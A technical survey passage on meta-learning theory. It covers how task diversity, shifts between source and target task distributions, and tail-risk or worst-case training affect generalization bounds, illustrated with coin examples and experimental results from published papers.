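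Spread inside the subspace helps when the learner has to find the subspace. It raises $\nu$, which lowers the error in estimating the shared directions and so the error on a target task of a given size that relies on them. Spread outside the subspace also makes the subspace harder to find. The shared directions are the top $r$ directions of the tasks' full second-moment matrix only if $\nu$ exceeds the largest variance outside the subspace. The bounds based on distance from a centre are therefore compatible with those based on coverage. All variation loosens the distance-based bounds when the centre is the only thing that tasks share, while the coverage-based bounds assume no variation outside the subspace.

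### Few-shot experiments on diversity

Experiments with neural networks have given less support to the idea that diverse tasks help. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) compared ways of sampling a meta-learner's training tasks. Models trained repeatedly on a limited set of tasks performed about as well as models whose tasks were sampled uniformly from the full range. Two samplers that increased diversity brought no significant improvement in performance and sometimes reduced it. One used determinantal point processes, which favour sets of dissimilar items, and the other chose tasks on which the model did badly. An earlier version of the study, *Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, used two standard image benchmarks, Omniglot and miniImageNet, and several kinds of meta-learner, including MAML and Reptile.

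These results are compatible with the theorems, which don't guarantee any benefit from diversity beyond good coverage. If tasks share five features and their coordinates are independent normal draws, 50 tasks already bring $\nu$ to about half its limiting value and 500 tasks to about four fifths, so even unlimited further tasks could raise it by only about a quarter. A limited set of image tasks may likewise cover most of what the test tasks require, especially when they all come from the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure coverage of a shared subspace, so this explanation remains untested for their networks.

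Datta and colleagues suggest instead that a sampler that increases overall spread may add variation outside the shared structure, which would explain why it sometimes does harm. Their evidence comes from simulated linear tasks, and they leave deep networks to future work. They also report Kumar and colleagues' explanation that networks rarely achieve the theoretical gains because they have limited capacity or are difficult to optimize.

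Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, view diversity more favourably and argue that MAML makes better use of it than ordinary pre-training does. They study the diversity of the training data, whereas Kumar and colleagues changed how tasks were sampled, so the two studies' conclusions about "diversity" can differ without contradicting each other. A direct test of the theorems would have to estimate which features the tasks share and then vary the spread inside and outside those features separately.

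## Error bounds when target tasks come from a different distribution

Most of the guarantees so far assume that source and target tasks come from the same task distribution. A hospital that adopts a model trained on patients elsewhere can't assume this. Let $Q_S$ be the distribution of the source tasks and $Q_T$ the distribution of the target tasks. When these differ, an error bound needs a measure of the difference, and the choice of measure matters a good deal.

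### A path from the forecast to the target task

Sloman and colleagues bound the epistemic error $e=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P,P)$ of a learner with predictive distribution $\hat P$ on a target task $P$. They travel from $\hat P$ to $P$ by way of three other distributions. $P_*$ is the best approximation to the source data that the learner's model allows, and $\bar P_S$ and $\bar P_T$ are the average data distributions of the source and target tasks. The path has four steps:

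- $\mathcal C=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P,P_*)$, the *lack of convergence*, which comes from scarce data or poor training.
- $\mathcal B=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_*,\bar P_S)$, the *approximation bias*, which comes from restrictions of the model.
- $\mathcal D=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\bar P_S,\bar P_T)$, the *extent of distribution shift*.
- $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\bar P_T,P)$, the distance from the average target data to the task that the learner actually meets.

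By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is never longer than the path, so

$$e\ \le\ \mathcal C+\mathcal B+\mathcal D+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\bar P_T,P).$$

Once the learner has trained, only the last step is random. Let $S_T=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q_T}[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\bar P_T,P)^2]$ be the spread of the target tasks. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance, gives for every $\alpha>0$

$$\Pr\big(e\ge\alpha+\mathcal B+\mathcal C+\mathcal D\big)\ \le\ \frac{S_T}{\alpha^2}.$$

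This is Theorem 1 of Sloman and colleagues with a corrected spread term. The published term is the largest variance that any single event's probability has across target tasks. It can be too small because the event that best separates a task from the average may differ from task to task. The two terms are equal when there are only two outcomes, such as heads and tails.

Suppose the source coins land heads 60% of the time on average. The learner's model cannot forecast above 0.55, and after limited training it forecasts 0.52, so $\mathcal B=0.05$ and $\mathcal C=0.03$. Half of the target coins have a heads probability of 0.6 and half 0.8, so $\mathcal D=0.10$ and $S_T=0.01$. By the theorem with $\alpha=0.2$, at most a quarter of the target coins have an error of 0.38 or more. The actual errors are 0.08 for the 0.6 coins and 0.28 for the 0.8 coins. The path from the forecast to a coin's heads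 probability passes through 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. For the 0.8 coins, every step goes up, so the path's length equals the error. For the 0.6 coins, the path goes up to 0.70 and back down to 0.60, so its length is 0.28, much more than the error of 0.08.

The decomposition is meant to guide decisions about training. In the hospital example, data from other hospitals reduce $\mathcal C$ but may increase $\mathcal D$. A deeper network reduces $\mathcal B$ but may increase $\mathcal C$ if data are scarce.

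Sloman and colleagues also use the distance $e$ to bound the expected log loss. When the number of outcomes is finite, this loss is at most the entropy of the target task, which is noise, plus $2e^2/v$, where $v$ is the smallest probability that the forecast gives to any outcome. For the 0.8 coin, $v$ is 0.48 and the loss exceeds the entropy by at most 0.33, compared with a true excess of 0.17. If a forecast gives some outcome a probability of 0.001, $e^2$ is multiplied by 2,000, so the bound is of little use for confident predictors.

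### When the average stays the same

$\mathcal D$ can be zero even when the task distribution has changed completely. For example, $\mathcal D=0$ when the source coins come from world 1 (all fair) and the target coins come from world 2 (half always heads, half always tails), because the average probability of heads is one half in both worlds.

A learner that matches the source average perfectly has an error of 1/2 on every target coin. The theorem still holds because $S_T=1/4$, which makes its bound on the probability of an error of at least 1/2 exactly 1. But estimating the spread from the source coins would give 0, which would wrongly imply that the learner makes no epistemic error. A small $\mathcal D$ is therefore reassuring only together with information about the spread of the *target* tasks.

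The path also doesn't account for adaptation. Suppose source and target coins both come from world 2, and a meta-learner tosses each new coin once and forecasts the same result for the next toss. Its error is 0, but the path has length 1, because the forecast is at distance 1/2 from the source average and the source average is at distance 1/2 from the coin. The theorem is better suited to learners that must predict without examples of the target task.

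For tasks with inputs, Sloman and colleagues compare the distributions of the label given the input. This makes $\mathcal D$ zero when only the distribution of inputs changes, although a learner may still predict badly on inputs that were rare in training. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study this case for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. They split its error into the error of the best possible predictor and the excess over it. A change of inputs adds a penalty to the excess that is proportional to the *Wasserstein distance* between the old and new input distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

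### Shift relative to the learner's model

Some shifts matter less for a particular model than $\mathcal D$ suggests. Sloman and colleagues therefore define a second measure,

$$\mathcal D_{\text{learner}}=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_*,\bar P_T)-\mathcal B,$$

which is how much worse the model's best approximation to the source data fits the target average than it fits the source average. By the triangle inequality, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_*,\bar P_T)$ is at most $\mathcal B+\mathcal D$, so $\mathcal D_{\text{learner}}$ is never larger than $\mathcal D$. Their Theorem 2 puts it in the place of $\mathcal D$ and is otherwise identical.

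In the coin example, $P_*$ is 0.55 and the source average is 0.60. If the target average is 0.70, both measures equal 0.10. If the target average is 0.56, $\mathcal D$ is 0.04 but $\mathcal D_{\text{learner}}$ is $0.01-0.05=-0.04$. Here the shift moves the data towards what the model can express, so the model fits the target average better than the data it trained on.

Sloman and colleagues interpret the theorem as a trade-off in which the learner must fit the source data without overfitting to them. However, the approximation bias cancels in the sum $\mathcal B+\mathcal D_{\text{learner}}$, which equals $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_*,\bar P_T)$. The new bound therefore compares $P_*$ with the target average directly, without the intermediate comparison to the source average. A close fit to the source data lowers this bound only if it also brings $P_*$ closer to the target average.

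### Target tasks near some source task

Suppose one knows only that every target task lies within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of some possible source task. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two possible source tasks. Let $\beta$ be the highest density that $Q_T$ gives to any target task, divided by the lowest density that $Q_S$ gives to one. For this *total variation neighbourhood*, Sloman and colleagues obtain

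$$\Pr\big(e\ge\alpha+\mathcal B+\mathcal C+\mathcal D\big)\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{\alpha^2}\Big(V_S+(\Delta+\varepsilon)^2\Big),$$

where $V_S$ is the variance, across source tasks, of the probability of one particular event. The factor $\beta$ converts an average over target tasks into an average over source tasks, since no target task is more than $\beta$ times as common among the targets as among the sources.

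This bound is true but uninformative, because the probability it bounds is zero whenever the right-hand side is below 1. Since $\beta$ is at least 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\Delta+\varepsilon$. But a step in the proof shows that every target task lies within $\Delta+\varepsilon$ of the source average, so the error can never exceed $\mathcal B+\mathcal C+\Delta+\varepsilon$. The assumption about densities also requires every target task to be a possible source task, so $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

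Each of the two ingredients is more useful alone. The distance argument gives

$$e\le\mathcal B+\mathcal C+\Delta+\varepsilon$$

for every single target task, with no condition on densities. If the source coins have heads probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 and every target coin is within 0.05 of one of them, the error is at most 0.25 plus $\mathcal B+\mathcal C$.

The density ratio leads to another short bound. Any set of tasks is at most $\beta$ times as probable under $Q_T$ as under $Q_S$. With $S_S$ as the mean squared distance of the source tasks from their own average, it follows that

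$$\Pr\big(e\ge\alpha+\mathcal B+\mathcal C\big)\ \le\ \frac{\beta\,S_S}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\beta=1.5$, $S_S=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$, this is 0.375. The bound has no separate term for the shift, and it uses the spread of the source tasks, which the learner has seen. But it requires $\beta$ to be finite, which rules out a move from world 1 to world 2, because world 1 never produces a coin that always lands heads.

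In simulations with a Bayesian learner and ten source tasks, Sloman and colleagues found that the error rose with $\varepsilon$. They note that a larger neighbourhood might raise the error by increasing $\mathcal D$ rather than the spread. In a separate test, they fixed the distribution of target tasks and used a learner that matched the source average exactly. The probability of exceeding a given margin was again higher for larger neighbourhoods.

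### The Iris test

Sloman and colleagues tested Theorem 1, with the published spread term, on a classic data set of 147 iris flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. They made ten source tasks by copying the data and changing the species labels at random with a chosen probability. The learner fitted a logistic regression to all 1,470 examples. Each flower had three possible target tasks, one that always gave the true label and two that each always gave a different wrong label. The probability of changing a label differed between source and target, which produced the shift.

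Across 200 runs with randomly chosen probabilities and $\alpha=1/3$, they compared the theorem's bound with the share of the 147 cases in which the error exceeded the margin. The share almost never exceeded the bound and was often far below it. They attribute the few apparent exceptions, at bounds close to 1, to an inaccurate approximation in their confidence band.

This test could not have exposed the mistake in the spread term. Let $p$ be the probability of the target task with the true label. The published term is then $p(1-p)$, and with $\alpha=1/3$ the bound is

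$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1/9}=9p(1-p).$$

The bound falls below 1 only when $p$ is above about 0.87, which happens in about a fifth of the runs in the set-up as described. In the other runs the bound is at least 1, so it can't fail. When $p$ is above 0.87, the most common target task is within 0.13 of the target average, so its distance from the average can't exceed the margin. Only the two rarer tasks can differ from the average by more than the margin. Their combined probability is $1-p$, and the bound is at least 7.8 times that.

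The published bound can fail when the margin is larger and the tasks are more evenly mixed. With three equally likely target tasks and a learner that forecasts the average perfectly, the error is always 2/3. For $\alpha=0.6$, the published bound on the probability of an error that large is 0.62, but the true probability is 1. The corrected term gives 1.23, which is valid but uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

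### Meta-learners with data from both task distributions

A learner that adapts to each new task needs a bound on its transfer risk. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, consider a meta-learner with $n_S$ tasks from $Q_S$ and $n_T$ tasks from $Q_T$, each with $m$ examples. It chooses a setting $U$ from a weighted training loss, with weight $w$ on the average loss over the source tasks and $1-w$ on the average over the target tasks. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between this training loss and the transfer risk on $Q_T$ is at most

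$$\frac{w}{n_S}\sum_{i\in\text{source}}\sqrt{\frac{K_m+I_i}{2}}\;+\;\frac{1-w}{n_T}\sum_{i\in\text{target}}\sqrt{\frac{I_i}{2}}\;+\;\text{a within-task term}.$$

$I_i$ is the mutual information between $U$ and the data of task $i$. $K_m$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and target distributions of a whole row of $m$ examples.

The proof extends the mutual-information argument of Jose and Simeone by a change of measure. Bounding a loss under the target distribution using rows from the source distribution introduces the log-ratio of a row's probabilities under the two distributions, and the average of this log-ratio is $K_m$. With more tasks, a well-designed learner depends less on any one of them, so the $I_i$ fall. More examples per task reduce the within-task term, but $w\sqrt{K_m/2}$ remains even with unlimited data.

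The term $\sqrt{K_m/2}$ can nearly equal the actual difference between source and target error. Suppose 60% of source coins always land heads and 40% always land tails, while the target coins are evenly split. If a learner always guesses the same side, its error rates on source and target coins differ by 0.10. $K_m$ is 0.0201 for every $m$, so $\sqrt{K_m/2}$ is 0.1003.

$K_m$ compares whole rows, so it can also detect changes that leave the average data unchanged. If the source coins come from world 2 and the target coins from world 1, $K_m=(m-1)\ln2$. This is zero for one toss per coin, like $\mathcal D$, but the term $\sqrt{K_m/2}$ is 0.59 for two tosses and exceeds 1 for four. If the source and target are swapped, $K_m$ is infinite for two or more tosses, because fair coins produce rows with both heads and tails, which world 2 never does. More examples per task never lower $K_m$, although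 they help with the within-task term.

Jose and colleagues tested the bound on simulated coins. The learner estimated each coin's heads probability by pulling the observed frequency towards a learned centre. Source coins had an average heads probability of 0.17 and target coins 0.44. As the numbers of coins and tosses grew, the gap levelled off above zero. When they varied the source average, the gap rose and fell roughly with the divergence. The best weight $w$ was generally between 0 and 1, so the learner did best when it used source data but did not rely on them entirely. A related bound on the excess risk accurately predicted the best $w$.

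They also prove a PAC-Bayes version, which replaces $K_m$ with the log-ratio of the probabilities that $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ give to the source tasks. A learner that minimizes a simplified form of this bound did better than one that minimizes the weighted training loss when there were few tasks and examples. But the shift term doesn't depend on the learner's choice of $U$, so it doesn't affect the minimization. The improvement came from regularization, which would also help without any shift.

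*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) considers learners that train on a broad range of tasks and then face a narrow subset. The mismatch between the two acts as a "persistent bias" that larger samples don't remove. Liu's alternative bound for this case avoids the mismatch term, but it improves little, and can get worse, when the added source tasks are only weakly related to the target. Liu's formula for the general case doesn't hold as stated, because it divides the mismatch by the number of examples per task. In the example with 60% and 40%, the formula would limit the gap to 0.01 with 100 tosses per coin, but the true gap is 0.10.

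### One unseen task

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, drop the target task distribution altogether and consider one new task $P$. The learner is MAML, with learned starting weights $w$ and one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $K$ examples of the new task. Let $F_P(w)$ be the expected loss on $P$ after this step, and $F(w)$ the average of the same quantity over the $n$ source tasks. If the loss is at most $M$ and its gradient at most $G$, then

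$$|F_P(w)-F(w)|\le\frac{4\eta G^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P_i)+(M+2\eta G^2)\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big(P,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nP_i\Big).$$

The distance from $P$ to the average source task limits the change in loss at the test point. The distances to the individual source tasks matter because the gradient step uses examples from the new task, so their coefficient is proportional to $\eta$.

The number $K$ doesn't appear because Fallah and colleagues pair each example of the new task with one from a source task, so that the two differ with probability $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P_i)$. Each differing pair affects only $1/K$ of the gradient, and the factors of $K$ cancel. If one compared the $K$ examples as a block, the distance could grow with $K$.

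For a small test, let the source coins have heads probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 in equal numbers, and let the new coin be fair. It coincides with the average source coin, so only the sum over individual tasks remains. With squared loss, $\eta=0.1$ and $G=2$, the bound is 0.16. If the learner starts from a forecast of 1/2 and takes its step after one toss, the actual difference is 0.004. (The theorem formally assumes continuous data, but the pairing argument works for coins too.)

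For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, the excess error on the source tasks falls in proportion to the total number of source examples. Most neural networks don't meet this condition. More source examples don't reduce the distances between the source tasks and the new task, but Fallah and colleagues note that someone who knows which source tasks resemble the new one can reduce the distances by giving those tasks more weight in training.

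*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) has a bound of this kind for a model $h$ that doesn't adapt. For any weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\mathrm{er}_P(h)\ \le\ \sum_i\pi_i\,\mathrm{er}_{P_i}(h)+L\,W_1\Big(P,\sum_i\pi_iP_i\Big),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A fair coin is an equal mixture of an always-heads and an always-tails coin, so with equal weights the distance is zero and the bound is exact. The average distance to the two source coins would have been 1/2. The Wasserstein distance also treats small changes as small. If every measurement shifts from exactly 1 to exactly 1.01, the total variation distance is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

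### Which terms one can estimate

Source data alone don't determine any of the shift terms. The terms also differ in what kind of target data they require.

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Distance from the forecast to the source average, at most $\mathcal B+\mathcal C$ | Fresh source examples |
| $\mathcal D$ | One example from each of many target tasks |
| Spread of the target tasks, $S_T$ | Several examples from each of many target tasks |
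| $K_m$ | Rows of $m$ examples from many source and target tasks |
| Distances from one new task to the source tasks | Many examples of the new task |
| Density ratio $\beta$ | Enough source and target tasks to compare how common each kind is |

Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that could compute every term exactly would already have solved its learning problem. They suggest estimating $\mathcal D$ in retrospect, from data gathered during fine-tuning or deployment. The bound for one unseen task has the same difficulty, since anyone with enough examples to measure the distances could probably learn the task directly.

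Total variation distance is also hard to estimate when there are many possible outcomes. Two samples of 100 draws each from the same uniform distribution over 10,000 outcomes share almost no outcomes, so the distance between their observed frequencies is about 0.99, although the true distance is zero. In their simulations, Sloman and colleagues used Pinsker's inequality, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, to replace the distance with an upper bound that they could approximate numerically. Jose and colleagues point to existing methods for estimating divergences from finite data, but a row of $m$ examples has many more possible values than a single example, which makes $K_m$ harder to estimate as $m$ grows.

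A sample of source tasks, however large, cannot show that $\beta$ is finite, because a kind of task that is absent from a thousand source tasks may still be common among the target tasks. Without target data, a learner has to assume some limit on the shift.

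## Guarantees for every nearby task distribution, and training for the hardest tasks

If we assume a limit on how far the task distribution can shift, we can calculate how much a given learner's performance could drop within that limit. The drop depends on how unevenly the learner performs across the source tasks.

### A bound from the variance of the loss

Take a learner that has finished training on the source tasks, and let $L(P)$ be its expected loss on a task $P$, after any adaptation to that task's examples. Over tasks from $Q_S$, this loss has mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. Let $r(P)$ be the density ratio, which is how many times as common $P$ is under $Q_T$ as under $Q_S$. Since $r$ averages 1 over the source tasks,

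$$\mathbb E_{Q_T}[L]-\mu=\mathbb E_{Q_S}\big[(r-1)(L-\mu)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb E_{Q_T}[L]-\mu\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,V},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{Q_S}\big[(r-1)^2\big].$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* of $Q_T$ from $Q_S$, which is zero when the two are the same. *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (2024) states an inequality for general distributions that takes this form when its free parameter is set to its best value.

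Suppose a classifier has an error of 0.05 on 90% of source tasks and 0.55 on the other 10%, the hard tasks. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.15. If hard tasks become 30% of the total, $r$ is 3 for hard tasks and 7/9 for easy ones, so the divergence is $0.1\cdot4+0.9\cdot(2/9)^2=0.444$. The bound allows the mean error to rise by $\sqrt{0.444}\cdot0.15=0.10$, to 0.20, which is exactly the new mean. A bound based on the total variation distance between the two task distributions, which is 0.2, would allow a mean of 0.30 for losses between 0 and 1.

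The bound is exact here because $r-1$ is proportional to $L-\mu$. It stays exact as the share of hard tasks grows, up to the point where every target task is hard, the divergence is 9 and the mean error is 0.55. The bound can be far too high when the shift is unrelated to difficulty. If tasks in French are as hard as the rest and their share rises from 10% to 30%, the divergence is again 0.444 but the mean error doesn't change.

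The task variability $V$ depends on the learner as well as the tasks. In world 2 (half always heads, half always tails), $V$ is 1/4 for a learner that always forecasts heads, but 0 for a learner that always forecasts 1/2, because its loss is the same on every coin. If tails coins become 60% of the total, the first learner's mean loss rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which is within the bound, and the second learner's stays at 0.25.

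One can estimate $\mu$ and $V$ from source tasks that the learner didn't train on. With few test examples per task, sampling noise makes $V$ look larger than it is, which makes the guarantee conservative. In the classifier example, the noise from using ten test examples per task raises the apparent standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.17.

### The worst fraction of tasks

Another way to limit the shift is to assume that no kind of task becomes more than $1/q$ times as common. The highest mean loss under any such shift equals the average loss over the worst fraction $q$ of source tasks. This average is called the *tail risk*, or conditional value at risk.

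This is because the target distribution with the highest mean loss gives the maximum weight, $1/q$ times the original, to the tasks with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. At that point, the chosen tasks make up a fraction $q$ of the source distribution. Moving weight from these tasks to any others would replace higher losses with lower ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, describe training for low tail risk as a game based on this principle, in which one player picks a subset of tasks with total probability $q$ and the learner adjusts to that subset.

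In the classifier example, if hard tasks become at most three times as common, they make up at most 30% of the total. The average over the worst third of source tasks is therefore 0.20. It is 0.30 over the worst fifth and 0.55 over the worst tenth.

The two bounds are related because a density ratio of at most $1/q$ implies a chi-squared divergence of at most $1/q-1$. The tail risk is therefore at most $\mu+\sqrt{(1/q-1)V}$. For the worst fifth of tasks, this gives 0.40 instead of 0.30.

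### Mean, quantile, tail and worst task

A learner can also train for low tail risk, or for low loss on its single worst task. Changing the aim can change which of two learners is better. For example, let learner A be the classifier above and learner B have an error of 0.15 on every task.

| Aim | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over tasks | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 90% quantile | 0.05 | 0.15 |
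| Mean over the worst fifth | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Worst task | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The 90% quantile is the smallest value that the learner's error stays at or below on at least 90% of tasks. Unlike the tail risk, it doesn't depend on how large the errors on the remaining tasks are, so learner A's quantile would still be 0.05 even if its error on hard tasks were 1.

Training for the worst task can also worsen average performance for little benefit when the worst task is merely noisy. Suppose half of the coins are fair and half always land heads, and the learner must forecast the probability of heads without seeing a toss. A forecast of 3/4 has the lowest mean squared loss, 0.1875, with 0.3125 on fair coins and 0.0625 on the others. A forecast of 1/2 has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.25 on both kinds of coin, but this raises the mean to 0.25. Compared with 3/4, it adds 0.1875 to the loss on the predictable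 coins and removes only 0.0625 from the loss on the fair coins, which nobody can predict. If the aim is to minimize the worst *reducible* error instead, the best forecast is again 3/4.

### Sine curves and alphabets

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, adapted MAML to minimize the worst-case loss. They sort tasks into groups (and call each group a task) and give each group a weight. They then alternate between changing MAML's starting parameters to reduce the weighted loss and shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so a low loss on the worst group guarantees a low average loss for every mixture of the source groups.

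In their first experiment, each task is a sine curve that the learner must fit from five or ten points. The curves are grouped by amplitude into narrow bands. The source tasks came from 95 easy bands with small amplitudes and the five hard bands with the largest amplitudes. The target tasks covered all 490 bands. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) later added a version of MAML that trains for tail risk. It draws a batch of tasks, adapts to each, and updates the starting weights using only the worst 30% of them.

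| Training aim | Mean error, 5 points | Worst band, 5 points | Mean error, 10 points | Worst band, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| Worst 30% | 0.89 | 2.91 | 0.54 | 1.70 |
| Worst band | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 1.68 |

(For worst-band training with five points, Wang, Lv and colleagues print 2.28, apparently a misprint of the 2.82 that Collins and colleagues reported.)

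Worst-band training cut the worst error by roughly a third but slightly raised the mean error. Tail training cut the worst error almost as much and lowered the mean. Wang, Lv and colleagues suggest that the mean fell because tail training is robust to the difference between source and target tasks. But 390 of the 490 target bands did not occur among the source tasks, so no guarantee for mixtures of source tasks applies to this test. The results depend on how well the network interpolates between small and large amplitudes.

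The second experiment used handwritten characters, with one alphabet per group. The learner had to tell 20 characters apart after seeing one example of each. On 20 new alphabets, worst-case training raised mean accuracy from 67.6% to 74.3% and accuracy on the worst alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4%. It lowered accuracy on the source alphabets from 99.2% to 92.2%, with each alphabet weighted by how often ordinary MAML sampled it.

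The two methods in this comparison differed in how they sampled alphabets as well as in their training objective. Ordinary MAML sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of possible sets of 20 characters it contained, while the worst-case method sampled all alphabets equally. An alphabet with 50 characters has nearly a billion times as many such sets as one with 25, so ordinary MAML almost never trained on the small alphabets. Equal sampling alone might have produced much of the gain.

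Training for the tail didn't always give the best results on the tail. On the same character test, Wang, Lv and colleagues report an average of 66.4% over the worst half of new alphabets after tail training and 68.5% after worst-case training. On a benchmark of small photographs, tail training did best on every measure, with a mean of 49.4% compared with 46.6% for ordinary MAML. That benchmark had only four target groups, so its "worst half" was two groups.

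### Quantiles across many tasks

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) minimize a quantile of the loss across tasks when the learner has no examples of the target task. Their method smooths the distribution of losses over source tasks before computing the quantile. The smoothed distribution extends beyond the largest loss in the sample, so a high quantile can exceed that loss.

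Eastwood and colleagues tested it on wildlife photographs, where each of 243 source cameras and 48 target cameras is a task. Compared with training for the mean, training for the 90% quantile lowered that quantile of the target loss from 2.73 to 1.81 and the mean from 1.31 to 0.98. They suggest that the target cameras may be an unrepresentative or especially difficult sample, which would favour robust training.

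On a set of molecules with about 44,000 target tasks, training for the 99% quantile raised the mean loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, and reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. But the tasks averaged 3.6 examples each, so a very high loss may reflect a few unlucky examples rather than a hard task.

The quantile has a simple interpretation only if source and target tasks come from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true and propose ensuring it by design, for example by training on 100 randomly selected hospitals before deploying to all hospitals in the country. A cap on the density ratio extends the guarantee to limited shifts. If no kind of task becomes more than three times as common, the share of tasks above the 90% quantile can rise from 10% to at most 30%.

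### Control problems and language models

Later work has applied these aims to other kinds of learner. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) uses tail risk to train models of dynamical systems. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, finding the hardest tasks takes a lot of computation because the learner must first attempt them. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) instead trains a small model to predict which tasks will be hard.

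*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such predictions are one step out of date, because each update changes which tasks are hard. The paper proves a bound on the prediction error that includes a term for this delay, proportional to the size of the update. Its own model predicts the losses after the update. The table shows average returns (higher is better) on the hardest 10% of tasks in five simulated control problems.

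| Control problem | Mean training | Tail training | Wen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −209.9 | −195.5 | −180.2 |
| Walker2d | −34.2 | −26.0 | −1.5 |
| Reacher | −31.1 | −26.5 | −27.8 |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| LunarLander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 265.8 |

Tail training did better than mean training on four problems and much worse on LunarLander, although it targets these tasks. With ten runs per method, none of the five differences reaches two standard errors, so the evidence that plain tail training helps or harms is weak. The newer method outperforms mean training by more than two standard errors on HalfCheetah, ErgoReacher and LunarLander.

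Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained language models on a fixed list of reasoning tasks. When they trained strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and an arithmetic puzzle got almost no training for long periods. Their method therefore also takes into account how fast each task is improving. The underlying training method compares several answers to the same question and provides no training signal when they all get the same reward. Tasks with many such questions get less training than their weight implies, so the new method also samples extra questions from them.

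On nine tasks, the setting that put the most emphasis on the worst task raised the lowest accuracy by 16 percentage points over the standard method and by 6 over a stronger baseline. Average accuracy fell as this emphasis increased. Unlike in the sine test, the learner trained and tested on the same tasks, so this emphasis could not raise the average by preparing the learner for a different mix of tasks.

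### How many tasks a tail estimate needs

An estimate of the tail depends on only a few of the sampled tasks. If a learner is fixed and its loss on each task is known exactly, then with 95% confidence the highest loss among 29 random tasks is an upper limit on the loss for at least 90% of all tasks. Covering 99% takes 299 random tasks. A learner trained on the same tasks needs more, because it may have fitted their peculiarities.

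The theorem of Eastwood and colleagues covers this case, but it guarantees an accurate quantile only when there are many tasks and many examples per task. They consider it impossible to compare tails meaningfully on popular benchmarks with four or six tasks.

Lv and colleagues give a bound for tail risk, but it contains the term $\frac{1-q}{q}$ times the maximum loss, which doesn't shrink as tasks are added. For $q\le1/2$ this term alone is at least the maximum loss, so the bound is uninformative for the settings in their experiments, which used the worst 30% or the worst half. Their experiments do show that the estimated boundary of the tail gets more accurate with more tasks, and that smoothing helps. Tail training also takes more computation, because to update on the worst half of a batch, the learner must evaluate twice as many tasks as it uses.

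### Kinds of task that the source lacks

Neither bound covers a move from world 2 to the fair coins of world 1, because the density ratio is infinite. A learner that predicts repeats has zero variance and zero tail risk on the coins of world 2 but does badly on the fair ones.

A limit on the chi-squared divergence likewise rules out new kinds of task. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that an event with source probability $p$ has target probability at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p}$. With a divergence of 0.444, tasks that make up 0.1% of the source can make up at most 3.8% of the target, and tasks with source probability zero can't occur in the target.

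A bound can allow for new kinds of task by assuming the maximum loss on them, but their share of the target tasks must be known or assumed. A lemma in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the maximum loss wherever the density ratio exceeds a chosen cap, and bounds the rest by the cap times the mean source loss. If 5% of target tasks are of a new kind and the others keep the source mix, the classifier with a mean error of 0.10 has a target error of at most $0.95\cdot0.10+0.05=0.145$.

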